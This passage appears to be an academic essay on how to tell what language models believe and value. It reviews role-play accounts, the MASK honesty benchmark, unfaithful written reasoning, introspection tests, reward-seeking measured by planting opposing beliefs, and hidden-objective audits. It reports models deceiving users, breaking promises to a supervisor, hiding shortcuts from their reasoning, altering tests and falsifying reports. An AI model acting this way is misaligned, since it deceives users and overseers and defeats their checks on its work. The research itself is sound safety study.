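One difficulty is that stakes described in a prompt are imaginary. The forum post reports that DeepSeek's R1 model went along with a harmful request even when a tag marked the scenario as fiction. A pretending model might therefore keep answering 450°F however high the stakes, and only its indifference to evidence about baking would reveal the pretense. Even testing its response to evidence would not expose a model that always gives the answer its grader would accept, if the grader had read the same documents and would be persuaded by the same baking trial.

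## Stated beliefs, played characters and self-reports

The tests of planted facts were meant to determine whether "the model" believed that cakes bake at 450°F. "The model" can mean the trained weights, one running conversation, or the persona the model speaks as, and an answer might express a belief held by one but not the others. Even if it is clear which one is meant, the answer may be insincere, and if the model is asked whether it meant what it said, that answer may be insincere too.

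### Role-play all the way down

*Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) gives the example of a GPT model that was asked what made it anxious and described its heart racing and palms sweating at the thought of giving a speech. The model has no heart or palms, so it can't have been reporting its own condition and instead answered as a nervous person would.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain everything a chatbot says as role play. On their account, any beliefs belong to the character the model is playing, just as Hamlet, not the actor, believes that the man behind the curtain is the king. An actor also has beliefs of their own, but they hold that a language model does not, because there is no true voice behind the characters.

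Shanahan and colleagues support this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having chosen one, and simply give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the chatbot's character. The conversation so far is compatible with many characters, and each new line rules some out.

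The game shows that perfectly consistent answers can have no settled fact behind them. The game is weaker evidence about ordinary beliefs, because a model that regenerates its answer about the capital of France will say Paris every time. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a model could commit to an object by writing it in a hidden monologue. Models that reason before answering can now do this.

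Another of Shanahan and colleagues' examples is harder to settle. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model answers that France is the champion. On one account, the model is sincere but out of date, as a person who said this would be. Shanahan and colleagues say that it is instead playing a well-informed person in 2018, just as the role-player plays an astronomy teacher of 1995. Both accounts predict the same answer, and both predict that the model will change it when told about the 2022 final. According to Berger and Dung, Shanahan later suggested that some chatbots may be best interpreted as having beliefs and aims.

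### Weights, conversations and personas

Chalmers accepts that we talk to something that has at least quasi-beliefs, and asks what it is. He argues that it isn't the weights, because they are an abstract object that might never run on any computer, they don't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behavior in different contexts. He argues that it isn't the hardware either, because a company may process one message in a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

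He settles on the thread, a series of model runs in which each run receives the conversation from the one before. A thread can remember what the user said and change its mind. It can also continue through a change of model, for example when a company sends easy messages to a fast model and hard ones to a slower one.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, agree that the conversation is a good candidate for the believer but argue that changing the model replaces the believer. When a model reads a token, it stores numbers that it can retrieve through attention when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on 64,000 such links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens). These links carry information that the text doesn't. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began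 the second line. If a different model took over partway through that line, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end with "habit".

This is also their reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that there is no lasting believer in a conversation because only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step to the next. The reply is persuasive if beliefs are internal states. But someone who looks only for the best interpretation of behavior has less reason to count two believers if the second model continues much as the first would have.

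Locating beliefs in the conversation raises another problem. Congdon points out that telling a model to act as a villain immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs, although the conversation continues. He concludes that these were never psychological states, only predictions about what such a character would say. Beckmann and Butlin consider the alternative that the beliefs belong to personas.

Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters and averaged each model's activations for each character. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among these averages. The main direction runs from characters like the Assistant, such as teachers and librarians, to ghosts and demons. In a conversation with repeated questions about its own experience, Qwen 3 32B drifted away from the Assistant's end and began to generate claims that it was conscious. Chalmers calls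 this kind of persona Aura, because many people write to him about such an entity emerging from their chats.

Beckmann and Butlin then edited the stored numbers from one of these conversations without changing its text. They shifted the numbers by about 15 percent along the Assistant's direction, only at the model's own earlier words. When they asked the model ten times who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited version called itself a language model every time. The persona was therefore partly a state the model carried forward, not just something it inferred from the transcript. This was a small, preliminary experiment on one model.

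If beliefs belong to personas, there are two ways to count believers. Each conversation might have its own Assistant, or a single Assistant might be present in every conversation the model has. Suppose that a model's training ended before a city elected a mayor, and that it later gives three answers about who won:

- In one conversation, the user pastes a credible news report that Ortiz won, and the Assistant says that Ortiz won.
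- In another, a different user pastes an equally credible report that Novak won, and the Assistant says that Novak won.
- Later in the first conversation, the user coaxes the model into a conspiratorial persona, which says that the count was rigged and that Novak really won.

| Who holds the beliefs | The Assistant's two answers | The two answers in the first conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer contradicts itself | One believer contradicts itself |
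| The conversation | Two believers disagree | One believer contradicts itself or changes its mind |
| The persona, in every conversation | One believer contradicts itself | Two believers disagree |
| The persona, within one conversation | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |

Anyone who counts contradictory answers from separate conversations against a belief assumes that one believer gave them all, since two believers who disagree can each be consistent. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a single Assistant present in every conversation would believe both reports about the election, but they find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times because of different experiences. They don't decide whether there is such an Assistant. In the branching test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the model reached different estimates even when it reasoned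 afresh from the same prompt.

Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish personas, which are stable and recur, from shallower roles. They cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that a model's representations of truth stayed largely intact when it convincingly played historical roles. The representations changed more when training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, made a model malicious in general. On this account, a model playing Darwin is still the Assistant underneath, and its answers in that role don't express the Assistant's beliefs. But the evidence is mixed. Ghosh's truth probes shifted when models played a scholar of 1500, and Beckmann and Butlin themselves cite a study by Lampinen and colleagues in which the direction for true and false claims depended on the persona.

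### How MASK separates error from lying

Once we have decided whose beliefs we are asking about, we can ask whether the answers are sincere. The MASK benchmark tests this by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. Ren and colleagues wrote about 1,500 examples, each based on a claim they knew to be true or false.

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the claim, for instance by asking it to write publicity for someone who would benefit.
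2. Neutral prompts ask about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, two more prompts ask about related details.
3. Another language model reads each reply and extracts the position it takes on the claim.
4. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A program compares this belief with the truth to measure accuracy, and with the pressured answer to measure honesty.

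One of the claims is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, which is true (it was 11.4 percent). Suppose the pressure prompt asks for a press release from a politician who says that poverty has almost disappeared.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 percent | Below 5 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Below 5 percent | Below 5 percent | No | No |
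| Below 5 percent | Above 5 percent | No | Yes |
| Above 5 percent | Avoids the question | Yes | No |
| Inconsistent | Below 5 percent | No belief recorded | No |

The second model is wrong but honest. The third model's answer under pressure is true, but it still counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's neutral answer.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6 percent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63 percent. GPT-4o lied on 44.5 percent. None of the models was plainly honest more than 46 percent of the time, since many avoided the question or had no consistent belief. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The automated labels also matched hand-made ones in only 86.4 percent of a sample of 150.

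The method requires assuming that the neutral answer is the model's belief, and that the model still holds that belief when it receives the pressure prompt. To support the second assumption, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claimed new evidence, since these might change the model's belief, and obviously fictional prompts, such as a request to say that the Moon is made of cheese.

The first assumption is harder to guarantee. Suppose the grade-seeker knows that the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon, but its grader thinks the Wall is visible. The grade-seeker will answer every neutral question that the Wall is visible, and MASK will record that as its belief. If a pressure prompt then gives it a reason to say the Wall is invisible, it will state its actual belief, and MASK will count the answer as a lie. Repeating the neutral question won't expose the error, because the grade-seeker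 will give the same answer each time.

To check MASK's labels, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, after its pressured answers, whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6 percent of the clear cases. This suggests that the labels aren't arbitrary, but it isn't independent evidence of belief. The follow-up question was designed to remove the pressure, so it was in effect another neutral question. A model could answer it by comparing its earlier reply with what it would say now.

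### Role-play or deceit

Smith and colleagues doubt that a benchmark like MASK can show which answers are deceptive. In one of its prompts, the model is a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply as fiction, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice and having him give his word that the documents were safe.

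MASK would label this dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that this type of example has no neutral question because the prompt supplies the facts. The "belief" that Gemini contradicted was therefore a detail of the story. An author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving anyone, and Gemini may have treated the task as writing fiction.

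Smith and colleagues looked for evidence that models recognize such prompts as artificial. They asked four Google models whether they would expect to meet these prompts in real use. All except Gemma, a small model, judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have raised suspicions the model didn't have while answering the original prompts. The novelistic details are better evidence in this respect, because Gemini added them before anyone asked it these questions.

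A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and neither did casting it as an obviously fictional character. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told it could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen.

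That would be a reasonable belief for a system in its position. A model can't observe itself from the outside, and its developer's instructions are some of the best evidence it has about what it is. But a test that compared its answer with the one it gives without the instructions would classify the answer as a lie. Still, the evidence shows only that Gemini kept its answer, and a model committed to following its instructions might do the same without believing it. The comparison with "pretend" makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

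Sometimes a false answer has a simpler explanation than belief or deceit. In an early version of another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would defeat any attempt to mislead the user. The wrong answer seems to have come from a conflict between refusing and following the instruction about format.

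Smith and colleagues compare this difficulty to one with animals. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is plainly skeptical. Most animals want food, safety and mates, so we can guess an animal's aims fairly easily and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both its aims and its beliefs. In a purely written conversation, a model's statements are also its only actions, so we can't check whether it acts consistently with what it says. Smith and colleagues think agents that use tools may be easier to judge because their actions can be compared with their statements, although their behavior also has more possible explanations.

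Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that a dishonest dealer has prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. They attribute the intention to deceive to the character and not to the model, though the customer loses the same amount of money either way. They concede that the distinction starts to look "a little moot" once a chatbot can send emails and affect the world. Berger and Dung reply that the distinction matters for judging risk. A model that only plays a crooked salesman should stop when the prompt no longer calls for one, whereas a model with its own reasons to deceive might go on deceiving in other roles. But the two are hard to tell apart, because role-play resembles real deceit by design and theories of role-play are often too vague to predict where they would differ.

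### What the written reasoning leaves out

Smith and colleagues regard a case as generally unambiguous when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the user. But a researcher who relied only on such admissions would count a model as honest whenever it deceived the user without stating that intention.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often a model's reasoning omits something that affected its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the hint was an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41 percent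 for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

Such an omission isn't necessarily a lie, because a model may be unaware of what swayed it, as people often are. But it removes the evidence that would help most in attributing a belief. A model that changes its answer to match a professor's may have come to believe that answer or may only be agreeing with it, and we can't tell which from reasoning that never mentions the professor.

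Training can also make reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google gives an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. One training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. The penalty had taught it, at least in part, to stop writing about shortcuts, so its silence was no longer good evidence that it wasn't taking them.

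### Whether a model can report its own states

If a model could observe its own states, researchers might learn what it believes by asking it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that stronger evidence of introspection would give us more reason to rely on a system's testimony about itself. But a model trained on many human descriptions of inner life can produce a plausible one without observing its own states.

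In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss two examples of models reporting on themselves. In the first, a model describes how it wrote a piece of creative text, and they deny that this is introspection. In the second, a model correctly works out its own temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the report depends on the state it describes.

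Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this standard is too low. A high temperature makes text more erratic, so a model can guess its temperature by reading its own output, but anyone else can make the same guess from the same text. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could using no more computation. In their experiments on temperature, models could seem to meet the looser standard but failed the stricter one.

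Another kind of experiment tests more directly whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can. Researchers trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character of a reply, and trained another to predict the same features from records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted itself better. When further training changed how GPT-4o behaved, its predictions partly followed the new behavior, without training on the new predictions. These results are some evidence that a model has privileged access, but only to what it would answer. The truth-teller and the grade-seeker could both predict their own answers perfectly, and would make the same predictions for all 100 easy questions.

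Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude could detect its own internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added a direction for a concept, such as shouting, to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

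A skeptic could argue that the added direction only makes the model more likely to talk about shouting, and that a question about injected thoughts prompts it to do so. That would explain how the model names the concept, but it explains less well why the model sometimes says it has noticed something before saying what. Still, the method misses four out of five cases in which researchers chose and added the state themselves, so it is far from being able to find a belief nobody knew was there.

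Even if a model had reliable access to its own estimate that a thin patient has a 30 percent chance of kidney disease, asking for that estimate would help only if the model reported it honestly. A grade-seeker with perfect access to its estimate would still report the guideline's 10 percent if its grader expected that answer.

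## Inferring values from good conduct

The grade-seeker reports the guideline's 10 percent because of its values, so predicting its answers requires knowing those values as well as its beliefs. Values are usually harder to infer. False beliefs tend to cause mistakes, so a model that succeeds at many different tasks probably has many accurate beliefs about the world. Success is much weaker evidence of the model's aims, because almost any aim can give it a reason to do its tasks well. Training adds to the problem because it rewards the same good conduct equally, whatever the motive.

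Suppose a user asks a model why a program fails its tests. The model finds the bug, fixes it, and mentions another one. It may care about the user, want a high score from whatever grades its work, or follow instructions without either motive. These possibilities lead to different conduct only in cases where helping the user, scoring well, and following instructions require different actions.

| Situation | Care for the user | Pursuit of the grader's approval | Obedience |
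|---|---|---|---|
| The grader checks the fix carefully. | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug |
| The grader checks only whether the tests pass, and the bug is very hard to find. | Keeps looking or admits failure | Alters the tests | Keeps looking or admits failure |
| The user orders a change that would erase the user's only backup, and the grader rewards following orders. | Warns the user first | Erases the backup | Erases the backup |

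### How much a character's actions reveal

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule measured how much of an agent's motives and values an observer can recover from its behavior. They had Llama 3.1 8B play characters crossing a text-based dungeon of 100 rooms. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine value systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The characters found objects they could take or leave, such as a heavy golden idol, and faced moral choices, such as whether to help an officer with a corrupt scheme in return for power.

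Starace and Soule trained neural networks on about 7,200 of these games and tested them on about 1,600 others. The networks identified a character's motivation 98 to 100 percent of the time, but its value system only 34 percent of the time. Guessing would get 11 percent of the value systems right.

They also measured the results in bits. It takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to specify one of four equally likely motivations, and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits to specify one of nine value systems. The information in a network's predictions is the uncertainty an observer starts with, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the prediction:

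I(Y; Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ŷ)

Here Y is the character's actual motivation or value system, and Ŷ is the network's prediction. The predictions provided 1.95 of the 2 bits needed to identify the motivation, but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the value system. Gaining 0.52 bits reduces uncertainty about as much as narrowing nine equally likely value systems to six.

Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to identify, at 59 percent. Starace and Soule's explanation is that betrayal takes a particular kind of act, while helping fits many sets of values. A lawful good character helps out of duty, a neutral good one out of compassion, a lawful neutral one because the rules require it, and a true neutral one to keep the balance. People observing a helpful chatbot have much the same difficulty inferring its values.

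It is less clear what the figure of 0.52 bits measures. The value systems were roles that a prompt assigned to a single model, so the networks were inferring the assigned role from the model's behavior, and the model played its roles unevenly. In one game, a warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reported the abuse to higher authorities. This action still scored 0.9 out of 1 for fidelity to the role. Starace and Soule think Llama's safety training probably explains such choices. They kept only games with an overall score of at least 0.7, but neighboring value systems sometimes received the same score for the same action. So some of the missing information was probably never in the characters' behavior.

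The result for motivations also needs qualification, because the networks received the characters' questions as well as their actions, and a character who asks what a scepter is worth reveals an interest in wealth. When Starace and Soule gave the same networks games played by three other models, accuracy fell to about 60 percent for motivations and to between 11 and 22 percent for value systems. The networks had apparently learned a good deal about how Llama 3.1 8B in particular plays. A better observer might also recover more than 0.52 bits. The experiment illustrates with numbers the ambiguity that Ng and Russell proved in theory, but those numbers are specific to this game and this model.

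### Setting the grader against the user

An observer can learn more by changing what a model believes. Behavior depends on both beliefs and desires, so if researchers change the relevant belief, the resulting change in behavior is evidence of the desire. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test whether models pursue their grader's approval. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever judges its work and acts on its beliefs about what that judge rewards, so earning high rewards is not enough to qualify.

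If we convince a model that its grader likes some harmless feature of code and the model then uses that feature more, there are at least two possible explanations. In Python, for example, a programmer can correctly build a list with either a loop or a more compact expression called a comprehension. A model that writes more comprehensions after learning that graders like them may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

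Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early tests. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then trained it further on documents about an invented European law that favored comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want its code to comply with the law and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please other authorities made similar inferences. The models' behavior changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the change whom each model was trying to please.

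The solution was to plant two opposing beliefs at once, through the same kind of synthetic documents that researchers use to plant false facts.

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops.
2. Train another copy on documents in which the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and measure how often each writes comprehensions.
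4. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first copy's rate.

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. A model that simply liked comprehensions would write them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap as a difference in log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to go further. On that scale, a rise from 95 to 99 percent about equals a rise from 50 to 84 percent.

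The documents described only what each authority wanted. They never showed an AI model complying, because the copies might then have imitated it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models may recognize this as a test. In one such test, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. This would have looked like loyalty to users, although the model's stated reason was the graders' approval.

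To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, because it had learned its target least well and came from a model that already favored the grader. Training had still moved its gap toward users on every set of tasks, so the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the size of any one gap.

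### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results may not hold for the o3 that the public used. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a programmer. With six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions, each checkpoint required 36 separately trained copies.

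Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's average advantage over each of the other three authorities grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest. The estimated probability of growth rounded to 100 percent in all three comparisons. The gaps among the other three authorities changed much less. But on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

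Coding style is a minor matter, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model needs a restricted editing tool to finish its work, but to get access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. | 40% | 87% |
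| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished. | 24% | 9% |

The copy of the late checkpoint that thought the grader rewarded honesty broke its promise in only 9 percent of runs. Anyone who watched only that copy would have judged it more honest than either copy of the early checkpoint. The conduct of the late checkpoint's other copy is strong evidence that this honesty depended on the grader. In one transcript, that other copy recalled that the leadership regarded broken commitments as a serious failure, considered how graders usually score such work, and described its own plan as "explicit deception".

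Before the researchers planted anything, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87 percent of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed it. A separate task where a model could falsify regulatory reports produced the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late checkpoint.

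The method also gave sensible results for models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks in a way that led them to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor on short Python tasks was 33 percentage points without this training and 86 with it. For Kimi K2.5, the gap grew only from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b was quicker to start seeking rewards.

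### Other explanations for the growing gap

The gap could have grown because later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents while they worked. They mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, even when Højmark and colleagues compared reasoning of similar length. The average gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the planted preferences correctly. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition, which weakens the check.

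A later checkpoint might also find it easier to believe that a grader cares about quotation marks than that a company's leaders do. When the researchers asked the models how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint rated them slightly lower than the early one did, by roughly the same amount for every authority. This is some evidence against the explanation, but a model's rating of a document in a prompt may differ from what it comes to believe through training.

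A third possibility is that graders are more closely associated with code than users or executives are, so a model that thinks harder about code will think more about graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so. The evidence also comes from a single training run, and planting beliefs might change a model in ways unrelated to the beliefs.

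Even if the gap does measure reward-seeking, it doesn't show why a model seeks rewards. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. The second model would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect anything the model cared about. A model might also regard the grader as the best evidence of what its developers really want. The documents stated that the leadership wanted the opposite, but a model could discount that. Such a model would follow the grader in every one of these tests because it was trying to obey its developers.

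### Moral answers and moral reasons

Many researchers study models' values by asking moral questions. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that good answers are not enough to show moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at one co-author's university, moral performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence means giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces these terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge.

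Haas and colleagues describe a "facsimile problem," the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of model design, which does not guarantee that the process producing a moral answer resembles the reasoning stated in the answer.

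Haas and colleagues propose tests designed to make a facsimile fail. The standard dilemmas and the published commentary on them are probably in models' training data, so they want questions that are not. They also want testers to repeat each question in different wordings and formats. In one study they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Finally, they want testers to vary the details of a case, including some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, it matters whether a lie to one's spouse protects a surprise party, but not whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

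Early results from tests of this kind are mixed. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asked eight models to identify the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, and then changed details that should make no difference. The number of features a model listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same. Models' verdicts may be less stable. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. A model could identify the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently.

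*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes challenging each step of a model's moral argument, on the assumption that an imitation of moral reasoning will fail when someone questions its inferences. This should expose a crude imitation, but a model that has learned many moral arguments from books has probably also learned the standard replies to objections.

### Whether the tests are too harsh

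Zhu and Lazar think some of the pessimism about models' moral reasoning comes from how researchers test it. They reexamined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote scoring criteria, such as whether an answer considers everyone affected. When Claude Opus 4.6 discussed a sample of 100 dilemmas, it met 71 percent of the philosophers' criteria, weighted by importance. Zhu and Lazar then asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had, and Claude's covered 89 percent of what the philosophers had included. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved more, from 54 to 86 percent.

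They also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria weren't general, although the benchmark required them to be. Rewriting these criteria raised models' scores by an average of 18 points.

This is a good argument that low scores on MoReBench don't show that models are ignorant of moral considerations, but it does less to answer the facsimile problem. A small model wrote criteria nearly as well as a leading one, which suggests that the task mostly requires knowing which considerations usually come up in such cases. A model could learn that from text without being able to weigh the considerations well. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish the knowledge shown by listing criteria from the ability to organize that knowledge into a reasonable answer.

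Both tasks also make it clear to the model that morality is the subject. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on models' moral abilities and found that most use prepared cases that highlight the morally relevant facts. Such cases can't show whether a model would notice a moral problem during other work. Snoswell and colleagues also object to scoring verdicts against a single right answer, since reasonable people disagree about morality. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) examines the structure of a model's judgments, so it doesn't rely on human answers.

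A model that passed all these tests could still have almost any values. Competence in Haas and colleagues' sense depends on which considerations determine an answer. If the grade-seeker's grader is an excellent moral philosopher, the grade-seeker will judge a lie differently when it protects a surprise party, but not when the day of the week changes, because those answers earn the best marks. A skilled swindler also needs to understand what people owe one another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a stronger sense of moral competence that includes motivation and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it. Answers to moral questions alone could hardly show that a model had this stronger competence.

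### Whether consistent preferences are values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices between possible states of the world formed a consistent ranking. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each of 23 models had to pick A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

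They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the model's choices as well as possible. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half the time. If x is higher by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it should choose x 84 percent of the time.

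A model that ranks all outcomes in a single order cannot have cyclic preferences, in which it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in large models "in a meaningful sense". They also report cases in which models valued themselves above people.

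*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reached a much more skeptical conclusion about cultural values. The researchers gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Sometimes they reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues also report that Mazeika and colleagues' main findings did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent.

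The disagreement is partly about method. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, combining both orders gives each option 50 percent, and the model looks indifferent in the fitted utilities. Combining answers therefore hides some of the instability that Khan and colleagues measured. Forcing a choice can also make a faint leaning look like a preference, which is why it matters whether the model can answer that it is indifferent. But neither point explains why the largest models had so few cycles, since leanings with no underlying order would produce many more.

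The low rate of cycles is good evidence of a ranking, but the ranking might not reflect the model's values. A model that always chose the outcome people write about more warmly would have no cycles, and neither would one that ranked outcomes alphabetically. A model that predicted which choice a grader would approve of could be just as consistent. The choices in the study also had no consequences. In Kocielnik and colleagues' steering experiments, directions that changed a model's description of itself did not change its choices in a game, which is a reason not to assume that stated preferences guide conduct.

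Khan and colleagues' results don't show that models lack values either. The order of the options also affects people's survey answers, and a model could have firm preferences about some matters without having a settled view on a survey's topics. The finding that irrelevant changes affected the length of models' lists of moral features more than their content also suggests that some responses stay stable under a change that disrupts others. Both 2025 studies tested models that are now old, so their figures are a poor guide to how stable current models are.

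### What a hidden objective looks like from outside

A trained aim can affect many of a model's answers without making any of them look wrong. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted beliefs in models about what reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the models then acted on those beliefs more generally. Suppose a model believes that reward models favor travel advice that mentions museums. A user who asks about Rome will get sound advice that includes a museum or two. An auditor who compared hundreds of answers might notice that museums come up too often, but only if they thought to count them.

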